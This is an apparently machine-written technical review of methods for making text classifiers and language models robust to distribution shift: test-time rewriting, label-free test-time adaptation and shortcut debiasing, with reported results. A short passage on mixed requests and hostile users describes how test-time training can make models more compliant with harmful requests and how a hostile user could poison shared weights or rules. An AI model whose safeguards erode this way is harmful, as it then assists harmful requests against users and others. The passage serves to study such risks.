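In-context rewriting raised accuracy by 5.12 points on sentiment, 7.18 on toxicity and 1.15 on news, an average of 4.48. Inserting words lowered accuracy by an average of 0.29 points, and substituting words lowered it by 0.53. Both methods choose new words that fit the sentence, but those words can still change its meaning, and neither method can turn slang into standard English.

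Plain paraphrasing produced an average gain of 4.79 points across the three tasks, slightly more than in-context rewriting, which O'Brien and colleagues describe as the best method overall. Paraphrasing came out ahead because it did much better on toxicity. The training examples in the in-context rewriting prompt helped on sentiment and news, but they did not make the rewrites look much like training data. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between the average film review and the average Amazon review rose only from 0.33 to 0.34 after rewriting. Much of the benefit probably comes from having several clear versions of the text, whether or not they resemble the training set.

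BERT's accuracy on ordinary test data rose slightly on sentiment and by 3 points on toxicity, and fell by 0.9 points on news. The other classifiers gained less. In-context rewriting raised T5's OOD accuracy by an average of 2.66 points and lowered that of Falcon, a 7-billion-parameter language model, by 0.67. Even for BERT, the gains recover only a small part of the accuracy lost to the shift. It scored 90.4% on Amazon reviews but still only 57.2% on the OOD sentiment sets.

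### Rewriting only the doubtful cases

Four rewrites of every input are expensive, and most of them make no difference to the label. O'Brien and colleagues therefore tried rewriting a text only when the classifier was unsure of it. They measured this by entropy,

$$H(x) = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log p(y \mid x),$$

which is 0 when one label has all the probability and highest when every label is equally likely. If H(x) is below a threshold, the system keeps the original prediction. The threshold comes from labelled ID data, so the rule needs no OOD labels.

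With BERT and in-context rewriting, this reduced rewrites by an average of 57.74%, though the reduction varied widely by task. The system rewrote 56.5% of the sentiment texts and 66.5% of the toxicity texts, but only 3.8% of the news posts. It kept 4.33 of the 5.12 points gained on sentiment, 4.45 of the 7.18 on toxicity and about half of the small gain on news.

The rule depends on the classifier being unsure when it is wrong. Shortcuts often make a classifier confident in wrong answers, as misleading word overlap did in Arora and colleagues' tests, and an entropy rule would leave such texts unchanged.

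### Holding the meaning fixed

A rewriter told to change details if necessary may add a complaint or soften an insult while imitating Amazon reviews, and the right answer for the original may then be wrong for the rewrite. Song, Ojo and Curry (2026) raise this objection in *Improving OOD Robustness via Background-Aware Test-Time-Augmentation* and propose a stricter prompt.

BA-TTA builds on the distinction between background and semantic features. Its prompt tells the rewriter to change only background features, such as tone and sentence structure, and includes a task-specific clause on what must stay fixed. For sentiment, this is the polarity, strength and target of the opinion. For toxicity, the rewriter must keep every insult word for word, which stops the language model from softening or removing the language the classifier is meant to detect.

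The next table gives BERT's accuracy on each OOD set, with Stable Beluga 2 as the rewriter for both methods.

| Test set | No rewriting | In-context rewriting | BA-TTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5 | 68.47 | 72.01 | 73.69 |
| DynaSent | 42.71 | 48.63 | 44.91 |
| SemEval | 44.97 | 47.96 | 49.21 |
| ToxiGen | 66.74 | 63.24 | 66.42 |
| AdvCivil | 30.46 | 52.79 | 67.23 |
| Implicit Hate | 64.53 | 66.49 | 64.59 |
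| News posts | 88.57 | 89.51 | 90.33 |
| Average | 58.06 | 62.95 | 65.20 |

Most of BA-TTA's advantage here comes from AdvCivil. Without that set, the averages are 62.7% with no rewriting, 64.6% with in-context rewriting and 64.9% with BA-TTA. AdvCivil also accounts for nearly all of the toxicity gain that O'Brien and colleagues reported. AdvCivil contains comments altered by an attack, and the samples in Song and colleagues' paper are full of misspellings such as "stuppid" and "idilt". Some of the gain on AdvCivil may therefore come from spelling correction, which is much narrower than adapting to a new style.

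The evidence for the stricter prompt is stronger with other rewriters. With GPT-4o as the rewriter, in-context rewriting barely changed BERT's average accuracy (from 57.9% to 58.1%), while BA-TTA raised it to 69.4%. On ToxiGen, GPT-4o's freer rewrites lowered BERT's accuracy from 66.7% to 58.4%. Evidently, a more capable rewriter is not safer when its instructions let it change the content.

BA-TTA takes slightly longer than in-context rewriting because its rewrites are longer. Producing four rewrites of a text took 2.60 seconds instead of 2.18 on film reviews, and 5.63 seconds instead of 5.01 on AdvCivil. That is tolerable for sorting a backlog of comments but slow for a live chat, and the rewriter needs far more computing power than BERT does.

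BA-TTA did not help on ToxiGen, which consists of short statements such as "they are taking all of our jobs". Such sentences have hardly any style that can be changed without changing their meaning. Song and colleagues also found rewrites that broke the rules of the prompt. One turned the title of the Nirvana song "Stay Away" into advice to avoid the album. Another turned a report about the Nigerian army and Boko Haram's food supply into a description of a product and its packaging. The training examples in the prompt were Amazon reviews, and the rewriter had copied their subject along with their style.

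### Mixed results on other tests

In-context rewriting has been less successful elsewhere. In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) tried it with three language models on four benchmarks. Two were adversarial, and for these they added a hint to correct any tampering. They treated the other two as OOD, one made up of product reviews from an Indian retailer and the other on medical diagnosis.

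Accuracy rose in six of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark and fell in the other six, and the pattern was hard to predict. For Mixtral, the largest model, in-context rewriting raised accuracy on the product reviews from 80.7% to 85.0% but lowered it from 80.2% to 69.2% on sentiment questions with attacked prompts. Some of these differences may be chance because the samples were small (the medical test had 100 cases). Yang and colleagues also noticed that the models tended to rewrite sentences in a more neutral or positive tone unless the originals were explicitly negative. This change in tone can change the answer in sentiment analysis.

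Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, report a clearer failure. They trained a model to identify what customers want, using 13,000 messages sent to human agents, and then applied it to messages sent to chatbots. This shift looks ideal for rewriting, because people write to chatbots less politely and less grammatically but about as informatively. Claude 3.5 Sonnet restyled any chatbot message that scored low on grammar, politeness or range of vocabulary to match the training data. Restyling lowered the model's accuracy by 1.9% compared with leaving the messages alone, while training on messages in several styles raised it by 2.9%. Zhang and Yu suspect that restyling removed small cues to the customer's intention. The model also classified each restyled message from a single rewrite, without using the original wording.

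Newer models seem to gain little from combining answers to several rewrites of a question. In *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models on standard benchmarks, not OOD sets. Newer models have since overtaken these. Taking a vote across answers to several paraphrases improved the accuracy of Haiku, the smallest model, by 1.8 points on average. Voting across repeated answers to the original question gained 0.9 points, so about half of the improvement required no rewriting. On a multilingual test, paraphrasing added 2.75 points for Haiku but only 0.25 for Opus, the largest model.

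Kozodoi and colleagues also compared paraphrases with copies containing random typos. The typos made the model's answers disagree more often (on 37.8% of questions, compared with 27.4% for paraphrases) but improved accuracy less. This fits the poor results of word insertion and substitution on BERT, since varying the input helps only if the question keeps its meaning.

### What rewriting assumes

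All of these methods assume a background shift, in which the wording differs from the training data but the meaning of the text and the possible answers stay the same. If a classifier has learned to associate "horror" with bad reviews, a faithful rewriter will keep the genre, so the misleading cue appears in every version and averaging repeats the mistake. Rewriting also can't help when the right answer is a new class, as when a review is mixed but the classifier can only output positive or negative.

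The rewriter must also understand the text. If it doesn't know that "sick" can be praise, it may turn "The film was sick" into four complaints, which will outweigh the original in the average. Song and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect less benefit where a shift requires specialist knowledge or where style and meaning are hard to separate.

A language model that can rewrite unfamiliar text well may also be able to classify it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by prompting Stable Beluga 2 to label the text directly. On the OOD toxicity sets it scored 71.8%, above the 64.7% that BERT reached with the best rewrites. On sentiment and news it scored 50.6% and 80.5%, below BERT's 57.2% and 89.7% with in-context rewriting. Rewriting was therefore worth the extra computation on sentiment and news, where the small classifier had learned the labels better than the language model had.

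## Can the model adapt itself while it is being used?

Rewriting slangy reviews leaves the classifier unchanged, so it learns nothing from them. Test-time adaptation tries to learn from earlier reviews to handle later ones better. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, distinguish adaptation from spending more computation on each answer, because adaptation changes something the system keeps, such as its weights or a stored memory.

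Adapting the model while it is being used could be a more general defence, since the developer doesn't have to guess the shift in advance, but the model needs a learning signal other than labels.

### Learning without labels

Sun and colleagues introduced test-time training for images in 2020. Their signal comes from a second task whose answers cost nothing, such as working out how far someone has rotated a picture. The developer trains one model on both tasks at once:

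$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\ell_{\text{main}}(x_i, y_i;\theta) + \ell_{\text{self}}(x_i;\theta)\big].$$

The system can't compute the main loss on a test input x, but it can compute the self-supervised loss. It takes a gradient step on that loss, θ′ = θ − η∇ℓ_self(x; θ), and makes its prediction with θ′. The hope is that features that help with the self-supervised task on an unfamiliar input will also help with the main task. However, the developer has to include the self-supervised task in the original training, so the method can't be used on models that someone else has already trained.

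Tent, a 2021 method, removes that requirement by minimising the entropy of the model's own predictions. The original version updates only the normalisation layers, a small part of the model that rescales signals as they pass through the network.

A two-label classifier shows what this loss does. Let p be the probability of "negative" and z = log(p / (1 − p)) the corresponding score, which is above zero when the classifier favours "negative". The entropy H then has the derivative

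$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p\,(1-p),$$

so a step that lowers H moves z further from zero, whichever side it started on. If the classifier gives a slangy positive review a 0.55 probability of being negative, as in the averaging example, minimising entropy pushes that probability up.

Minimizing entropy can improve accuracy only through the weights that different texts share. If the classifier is right about most slangy reviews, becoming more confident about those may shift its doubtful predictions toward the correct label, but the same process shifts them toward the wrong label if it is wrong about most of the reviews. The loss is the same in both cases. A useless model can also minimize it, because a model that labels every text "negative" with complete confidence has an entropy of zero.

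Models do reach that minimum in practice. *CAMA* (2026) proves that, in models that match images with text, corrupted images bias the predictions towards some classes and entropy minimisation amplifies the bias into collapse. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tracked how often such a model predicted each class, and found that the distribution grew more lopsided over the stream until it collapsed. The inputs were images, but entropy minimisation would also push a text classifier with a similar bias to exaggerate it.

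### Question answering under three kinds of shift

Few studies have tested a defence against several kinds of shift. In *Robust Question Answering against Distribution Shifts with Test-Time Adaptation*, Ye, Ding and colleagues (2023) tested adaptation on three. They trained two sizes of XLM-R, a multilingual model, to find the answer to an English question in a passage. They then tested the models on questions garbled by speech recognisers, keyboards and translation software; questions in other languages; and questions from five other English datasets, including news and trivia.

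The model answered each batch before learning from it. Ye and colleagues compared Tent, here updating all the weights, with two other methods. Pseudo-labelling treats the model's most probable answer as correct and trains on it. Online imitation learning (OIL), their own method, takes the labels from a second copy of the model, the expert, which changes very slowly:

$$\theta_{\text{expert}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{expert}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.99 \text{ or } 1.$$

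OIL also skips an example when the adapting model's prediction is too far from the expert's label. These measures keep the adapting model near its starting point. The table shows the percentage of the larger model's answers that were exactly right. It includes xTune, a robust training method that developers apply before deployment.

| Method | Artificial noise | Natural noise | Languages (XQuAD) | Languages (MLQA) | Other domains | Average |
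|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 65.55 | 64.17 | 63.15 | 53.87 | 46.18 | 58.58 |
| Tent | 52.91 | 54.29 | 63.22 | 52.72 | 49.65 | 54.56 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 71.26 | 69.32 | 64.05 | 54.27 | 50.12 | 61.80 |
| OIL | 71.57 | 70.11 | 64.19 | 54.41 | 49.93 | 62.04 |
| xTune | 70.11 | 67.20 | 65.00 | 56.30 | 48.94 | 61.51 |
| xTune, then OIL | 76.13 | 73.69 | 65.83 | 56.24 | 51.00 | 64.57 |

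OIL improved results in every column, and most defences against typos or synonyms don't help that broadly. It gained about six points on noisy questions and nearly four on new domains, but only about one or less on new languages. Adaptation and robust training also seem to help in partly different ways, since combining them gained six points on average and each alone gained about three.

Tent was much less reliable. On artificial noise, it lowered the larger model's score by more than 12 points but raised the smaller model's from 66.64% to 68.02%. Pseudo-labelling could also badly hurt performance. On SearchQA, one of the new domains, it reduced the xTune model's score from 32.92% to 18.33%, although it raised the ordinary model's from 29.56% to 41.26%. A developer can't easily predict such a failure. Ye and colleagues note that test data is usually unavailable for choosing settings such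 as the learning rate, and once the system is running there are no labels for checking whether its accuracy is rising or falling.

### Training on similar text

Training a model on its own predictions can only reinforce them. Real text is a safer signal, and *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models* (Hardt and Sun, 2023) describes a system that retrieves it from a database. For each input, the system finds the 50 most similar texts among 210 million sequences from the Pile, a large collection of training text. It takes gradient steps on these neighbours one at a time, nearest first, and applies the model to the input. It then restores the original weights, so mistakes on one input cannot affect the next.

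Hardt and Sun measured how well the adapted models predicted text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. For a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, the average fell from 1.07 to 0.85. The gain was largest on text unlike the model's training data. It fell from 1.95 to 0.51 on computer code from GitHub, but only from 0.96 to 0.88 on ordinary web pages. On one collection of books it rose slightly, from 0.96 to 1.00. Putting the neighbours in the prompt instead of training on them lowered the average only to 1.06, though GPT-2 was not trained to use retrieved text.

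The search used the same text that the model then had to predict, which could have skewed the results. Hardt and Sun therefore repeated the test, searching with the first half of each text and predicting the second half. The results typically changed by less than 1%.

The method needs considerable storage and time. The database and its index take up 2.1 terabytes, which Hardt and Sun spread over 180 servers, and a search took 1.35 seconds on average before any training began. The database must also contain text that resembles the input, so in effect the developer must already have unlabelled data from the test distribution and only need to find it. That won't be true of slang that appeared last month. Predicting text better also doesn't guarantee better answers, and Hardt and Sun leave tests on other tasks to future work.

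They also tried a simpler method, dynamic evaluation, which trains on the first half of the input. It needs no database, but it began to overfit after seven steps and reached an average of only 1.03.

### Making the question less surprising

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, also train on the input itself. Their method, TLM, adapts a language model to users' questions by minimising the perplexity of each question x. For a question of T tokens and a model with parameters Θ, this is

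$$\mathcal{P}(x;\Theta) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1};\Theta)\Big).$$

TLM does not treat all questions equally. Hu and colleagues found that questions with high perplexity contributed more to adaptation, and that training on those with very low perplexity could do harm. They therefore multiply the loss by a weight

$$S(x) = \lambda\,\frac{\mathcal{P}(x;\Theta)}{\mathcal{P}_0} \ \text{ if } \mathcal{P}(x;\Theta) > \mathcal{P}_0, \qquad S(x) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise},$$

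with λ = 0.1 and a threshold 𝒫₀ of e³, or about 20. TLM skips a question with a perplexity of 15, and one with a perplexity of 60 counts three times as much as one just over the threshold.

The method also leaves the original weights unchanged. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product BA of two much smaller matrices to a weight matrix W and trains only B and A. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before. When Hu and colleagues adapted a model to specialist questions and then tested it on school maths, LoRA preserved more of the model's original ability than updating every weight did.

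It is not obvious that predicting the question better should improve the answer. Hu and colleagues' argument considers a single small step. Let y be the right answer, and define two gradients:

$$g_x = \nabla_\Theta \log p(x;\Theta), \qquad g_y = \nabla_\Theta \log p(y \mid x;\Theta).$$

A step of size η that makes the question likelier changes the parameters to Θ′ = Θ + ηg_x. A first-order Taylor expansion then gives the effect on the right answer:

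$$\log p(y \mid x;\Theta') = \log p(y \mid x;\Theta) + \eta\, g_x^{\top} g_y + O(\eta^2).$$

A small enough step makes the right answer more likely if the inner product of the gradients is positive, and less likely if it is negative. If it is zero, the outcome depends on the higher-order terms. Hu and colleagues assume that the inner product is non-negative when the question and answer are closely related in meaning. They tested this assumption with Llama 3.1 8B on 400 batches of 50 question-answer pairs, and it held in 98.75% of cases.

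That is encouraging, but the check is easier to pass than the task it stands for. An average over 50 pairs can be positive when some of the individual pairs are negative, and TLM's main experiments update on one question at a time. They also use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each part of the gradient, so the actual step doesn't point exactly along g_x. A further gap is that a wrong answer y′ can become likelier by a larger amount than the right one. For the right answer to gain ground, the model needs

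$$g_x^{\top}\,(g_y - g_{y'}) > 0,$$

which the check does not cover.

The method also cannot be relied on to fix shifts in how text relates to the correct answer, because the gradient g_x depends only on the question. If "The film was sick" used to be a complaint and is now praise, the update is identical in both cases, so nothing in it favours the new answer. Similarly, learning to predict the wording of horror reviews gives a model no evidence about whether "horror" is a misleading cue.

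### How well TLM works

Hu and colleagues built AdaptEval, a benchmark of specialist questions in four domains, general instructions, and reasoning problems. They scored the specialist answers and instructions by ROUGE-Lsum, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer. Most of the tests were offline, so the model could adapt to the whole set of questions before giving its final answers. In an online test, the model answered questions as they arrived and updated after every 100. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B.

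| Method | Geography | Agriculture | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.2450 | 0.0834 | 0.1265 | 0.2329 |
| Tent, offline | 0.0778 | 0.0067 | 0.0105 | 0.0372 |
| TLM, offline | 0.3212 | 0.1319 | 0.2372 | 0.3242 |
| Tent, online | 0.0804 | 0.0112 | 0.0142 | 0.0489 |
| TLM, online | 0.2787 | 0.1579 | 0.1340 | 0.2455 |

Offline, TLM raised the scores by between 31% and 88%. Online, agriculture scores rose even more than they had offline, but medicine and finance scores rose only 5% to 6%. The online figures are the better guide to a live service. The paper's headline claim of at least 20% improvement on specialist questions comes from the offline tests, and two of those results fall short: Llama 2 13B gained 15.9% on finance, and Qwen2.5 7B gained 16.3% on geography.

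ROUGE scores also rise when an answer has the right length and vocabulary, so some of the improvement may be in style. This is less of a concern for the reasoning tests because they require an exact match. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, TLM raised Llama 3.2 3B's score from 77.56% to 90.96% and Llama 3 8B's from 76.10% to 80.74%. Qwen2.5 7B barely changed, going from 83.78% to 84.24%.

Tent may have collapsed on the specialist questions because minimising entropy penalises uncertainty at every word. A model should be somewhat unsure of its next word, since a good answer can continue in many ways. Each bad word also becomes part of the context for the next. Tent did far less damage on maths, where it left Llama 3 8B at 75.78%.

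Weighting the questions mattered less than the objective. For Llama 3 8B in the offline tests, minimising perplexity on all questions produced nearly all of the gain, and favouring surprising questions added between 0.6% and 5.1%. The weighting helped mainly in the online test, where it reduced training steps from 5,000 to 1,514 because many questions fell below the perplexity threshold as the model adapted.

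### Storing rules instead of changing weights

A system can also learn by keeping notes. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models*, leave the model frozen and build up a collection of written rules from its own better and worse answers. The method, TF-TTCL, works through the following steps for each question:

1. **Retrieve:** find up to 30 rules to follow and 30 mistakes to avoid, choosing those most similar to the question, and add them to the prompt.
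2. **Explore:** answer the question, then rewrite it in four ways and answer each version.
3. **Compare:** sort the answers into better and worse. If the question has a single right answer, the majority answer counts as better. For open-ended questions, the better answers are those closest to the answer to the original wording.
4. **Summarise:** take the answer with the lowest perplexity from each group, and have the model write one rule to follow and one mistake to avoid.

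One of the paper's examples asks how many slices each person gets when Henry and three friends share seven pizzas, each cut into eight. The resulting rules are to count everyone mentioned and to avoid dividing by the number of friends alone. If all five answers to a question disagree, the system writes no rule. The system deliberately chooses the lowest-perplexity answer from the worse group because that is the mistake the model is most confident about.

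Zheng and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 3.1 8B, strictly online, with one pass through the questions. The first four columns show accuracy on maths and science problems, and the last shows the average ROUGE-Lsum score across Hu and colleagues' four specialist domains.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Minerva | Specialist domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 82.49 | 49.20 | 3.33 | 20.96 | 0.1731 |
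| Tent | 70.20 | 49.20 | 10.00 | 21.32 | 0.1724 |
| TLM | 85.06 | 50.00 | 6.67 | 19.49 | 0.1811 |
| TF-TTCL | 87.49 | 54.00 | 13.33 | 24.63 | 0.2194 |

TF-TTCL came first on every test. The AIME result means little by itself, since the gain amounts to three of the exam's 30 problems. TLM's average gain on the specialist domains was under 5%, in line with its weaker online results in Hu and colleagues' own study.

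Tent's results are harder to reconcile. On geography questions, Tent lowered the model's score from 0.2450 to 0.0804 in Hu and colleagues' online test but raised it from 0.2441 to 0.2682 in Zheng and colleagues' test. The models were closely related and the questions came from the same benchmark, so the settings probably explain most of the difference. Someone deploying Tent would have no labels for checking which settings help and which ruin the model.

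The content of the rules matters more for some tasks than for others. Replacing relevant rules with randomly chosen ones left accuracy on GSM8K practically unchanged, at 87.41%. On finance questions, it lowered the score from 0.2863 to 0.2665, still well above the unadapted model's 0.2251. Much of the improvement on GSM8K may therefore come from general advice to be careful.

### Rewarding the majority answer

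A model can also use agreement among its answers to update its weights. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which the model answers each question 64 times and the most common answer serves as the label. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, and training makes rewarded answers more likely.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on a test of graduate-level science. Training on one maths benchmark also improved results on others, so the model was not just memorising its answers to particular questions.

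These figures aren't comparable to TLM's online results because Zuo and colleagues trained on the test questions before measuring accuracy. For AIME, they trained for 80 rounds, using about 5,000 sampled answers per problem. Zheng and colleagues point out that real requests arrive one after another and need an immediate answer. Several passes over the data are reasonable for someone labelling a fixed archive, who has every document from the start and can wait, but not for a chatbot whose users are waiting for replies.

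The method also depends on the majority being right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the case of two possible answers, where voting helps only if each sample is right more than half the time. If each sample is right with probability 0.6, a vote among 65 independent samples is right about 95% of the time. If the probability is 0.4, the vote is wrong about 95% of the time, and adding more samples makes a wrong result more likely.

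A wrong vote does less damage when there are many possible answers, because most rewards can still be correct. Suppose 20% of the samples say 36, 15% give the right answer, 42, and the other 65% are scattered over different wrong answers. The vote picks 36, but the scattered answers still correctly get a reward of 0. *TRUER* (2026) describes this as the "lucky hit" effect. However, the only answer that training reinforces is 36, which is wrong.

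*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that rewarding a popular wrong answer makes it more common in the next round, which strengthens its majority. The study also found that wrong majorities become much more frequent as questions get harder, and hard questions are where a model most needs to improve.

A common training rule makes weak majorities especially influential. It divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. When a fraction f of the samples match the label, each match then has a weight of

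$$\frac{1-f}{\sqrt{f(1-f)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}},$$

which is 0.5 when 80% agree and 2 when only 20% do. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore withholds the positive reward unless one answer is clearly ahead. That prevents some errors, but it cannot help when the model is consistently and confidently wrong.

### Mixed requests and hostile users

Benchmarks usually contain one kind of question, but a model in public use receives maths problems alongside requests for poems and attempts at abuse. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, trained five small models on a mixture of competition maths problems and requests that a model should refuse. They extended the training so that each model still saw as many maths problems as before.

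In every case, the models did worse at maths when trained on the mixtures than when trained on maths alone. Llama 3.2 3B rose from 22.0% to 31.5% with maths alone, but fell to between 18.1% and 21.7% with the mixtures. In the training logs, models fell back on stock phrases, and one often gave 0 as the answer regardless of the problem.

Majority voting also strengthened a model's existing tendency to refuse or comply with the added requests. Models that mostly refused usually refused more often afterwards, while one model that mostly complied with a particular set became more compliant. After training that included 50 ordinary, harmless instructions, the three models in that test also became more willing to comply with harmful requests, and their maths gains shrank. An attacker could produce a stronger effect by writing the inputs deliberately, and simple filters did not remove the problem.

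Freezing the weights doesn't remove this risk, because a stored rule can outlast the conversation that produced it. Zheng and colleagues warn that TF-TTCL may be more vulnerable to malicious prompts and recommend checking inputs. If users share one set of rules or weights, a hostile user can influence the answers others receive.

### Drift, forgetting and resets

Even with no attacker, an adapted model's answer depends on what other people asked earlier and in what order. Ye and colleagues tested this by giving their model one language after another, from Spanish to Hindi, without resetting it. Pseudo-labelling often made the model perform worse than it did without adaptation, especially towards the end of the sequence. OIL, which uses a slowly updated expert, still helped with almost every language.

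Adapting to a long stream of inputs can make a model fail. *Dynamic Duos for Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that entropy minimisation can reduce a model's accuracy to a few percent, after which it doesn't recover. AI agents may face a similar problem within a single task, because they take many steps to complete it. *No Time Like the Present* (2026) studies agents that train on their own actions and reasoning, where a repeated phrase can keep returning as training text.

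The usual remedy is to restore the original weights, though researchers differ on when to do it. Hardt and Sun do it after every input. *Dynamic Duos* does it when a label-free warning signal suggests collapse. Shen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation*, start each session with a fresh adapter and update it only when a score for biased content crosses a threshold, so there are fewer updates and less drift. Shao, Li and colleagues (2026) take a similar precaution in *LiST*, which mixes several trained adapters for each input but reverts to a default mixture unless the new one passes a set of checks.

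Each reset also discards whatever the model had learned. Resetting after every input is safest, but then the model can't use anything from the first 999 slangy reviews, and it can learn little from a single short one.

### Computing cost and access to weights

Updating weights takes more computation and memory than answering alone, because the system has to calculate gradients as well as predictions. TF-TTCL avoids gradients but generates several answers. Generating them in parallel increased the response time from 2.05 seconds to 4.11, and generating them one after another increased it to 10.25.

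A method that takes less computation is to correct the model's internal activations, the numbers passing between its layers, so that their averages and spreads match those for normal inputs. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models that answer questions about images. The best online version recovered only 9% to 15% of the accuracy lost to blur, noise and other corruptions. The corruptions altered each part of each image differently, so a shared correction could undo little of their effect. Typos might pose the same problem, since each one breaks up a different word, but the study did not test text.

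Tent, TLM and test-time reinforcement learning all require access to the weights, which customers of a commercial model usually don't have. TF-TTCL can work through a company's interface. It raised the score of Qwen-Plus, a commercial model, from 30.00% to 76.67% on AIME 2024 (from 9 problems to 23) and from 0.2647 to 0.2831 on finance questions.

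## Can a model be trained to rely on features that survive a shift?

Rewriting a text leaves a misleading cue in place, and adapting a model without labels can't reveal that the cue is misleading. A developer who controls training can try to keep the model from relying on the cue at all.

### Word overlap as a shortcut

The standard example is natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A common training set, MNLI, contains 392,702 such pairs. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses.

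McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked at the MNLI pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in 2,158 of these pairs and doesn't in 261, so a model that treats full overlap as entailment is right about 89% of the time. The exceptions are also less instructive than their number suggests, because in 133 of them only the premise contains a negation ("I don't care" and "I care"), which the model can handle with a second shortcut.

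McCoy and colleagues then built HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs in which the overlap rule is right half the time. For example, "The actor was paid by the judge" does not entail "The actor paid the judge". BERT scored 84.1% on MNLI but answered "entailment" to almost everything in HANS. It misclassified every pair that swaps subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". People recruited online averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, but they did about equally well whether or not the overlap rule held, so difficulty alone doesn't explain BERT's one-sided errors.

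HANS results may still overstate the problem. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022), a conference talk, compares HANS with high-overlap pairs from MNLI. Where the premise did not entail the hypothesis, BERT was right on 12.9% of the HANS pairs and 82.5% of the MNLI pairs. The HANS templates use constructions that are rare in MNLI, so some of the errors probably come from unfamiliar grammar.

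### Training beside a model that sees only the shortcut

Two research groups proposed the same remedy in 2019: Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He, Zha and Wang, in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*. The developer first trains a small model that sees only the shortcut, such as the share of hypothesis words that appear in the premise. The main model then trains as half of a pair. If b is the shortcut model's probability for a label and p is the main model's, the pair's prediction and loss are

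$$\hat p(y\mid x)=\frac{b(y\mid x)\,p(y\mid x)}{\sum_k b(k\mid x)\,p(k\mid x)}, \qquad \ell=-\log \hat p(y\mid x).$$

Training changes only the main model, and the developer discards the shortcut model before use.

Suppose the main model gives each of two labels a probability of 0.5. The pair's prediction is then the same as the shortcut model's. If the shortcut model gives the right label a probability of 0.9, the loss is −log 0.9 ≈ 0.11. If it gives the right label a probability of 0.1, the loss is −log 0.1 ≈ 2.30. Ordinary training would assign both examples a loss of 0.69, so the new loss gives more weight to the examples that the shortcut model gets wrong.

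It also prevents the main model from lowering the loss by copying the shortcut. Suppose the shortcut holds in nine examples out of ten and the main model learns to make the same predictions as the shortcut model. The loss falls from 0.11 to 0.01 on the nine examples but rises from 2.30 to 4.41 on the tenth, so the average rises from 0.33 to 0.45. In ordinary training, the same copying would lower the average from 0.69 to 0.33.

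The gradient shows why the method can also run out of material. For the main model's score s_k for label k,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_k}=\hat p(k\mid x)-\mathbf{1}[k=y].$$

He and colleagues point out that the gradient is zero when the shortcut model is certain and correct, so the main model learns nothing from that example. When the shortcut model has no information and spreads its probability evenly, the gradient is the same as in ordinary training.

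Clark and colleagues tested this product and three alternatives on BERT. The first, reweighting, multiplies each example's ordinary loss by 1 − b(y | x), so an example whose correct label gets probability 0.9 from the shortcut model has a weight of 0.1. (Related methods reweight whole groups by their loss.) The second, the learned mixture, trains the main model to set how much weight the shortcut model gets on each input. The third adds a penalty to the learned mixture that discourages the main model from setting this weight close to zero.

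| Training method | HANS accuracy | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.40 | 84.24 |
| Reweighting | 69.19 | 83.54 |
| Product | 67.92 | 82.97 |
| Learned mixture | 64.00 | 84.29 |
| Learned mixture with penalty | 66.15 | 83.97 |

The bias product method raised accuracy on HANS by 5.5 points and lowered it on MNLI by 1.3. Plain reweighting did better on both, but Clark and colleagues saw large differences between runs, so a gap of about a point between the methods means little.

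Clark and colleagues exposed a weakness in reweighting with an artificial cue that usually ruled out one of three labels without indicating which of the other two was right. The shortcut model gave the right label a probability of about 0.5 on nearly every example, so all the weights were similar and reweighting changed little. Once the cue became random, reweighting scored 70.4%, compared with 77.3% for the product method and 68.1% for ordinary training.

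The product assumes that, for a given label, the shortcut is independent of everything else in the text. Clark and colleagues broke this assumption by adding a second token that indicated when the shortcut was unreliable. On those examples, the main model learned to cancel out the other model's prediction. Used alone, it gave the label suggested by the shortcut a probability of only 22.5%, compared with a third for an unbiased model. The learned mixture avoided this overcorrection.

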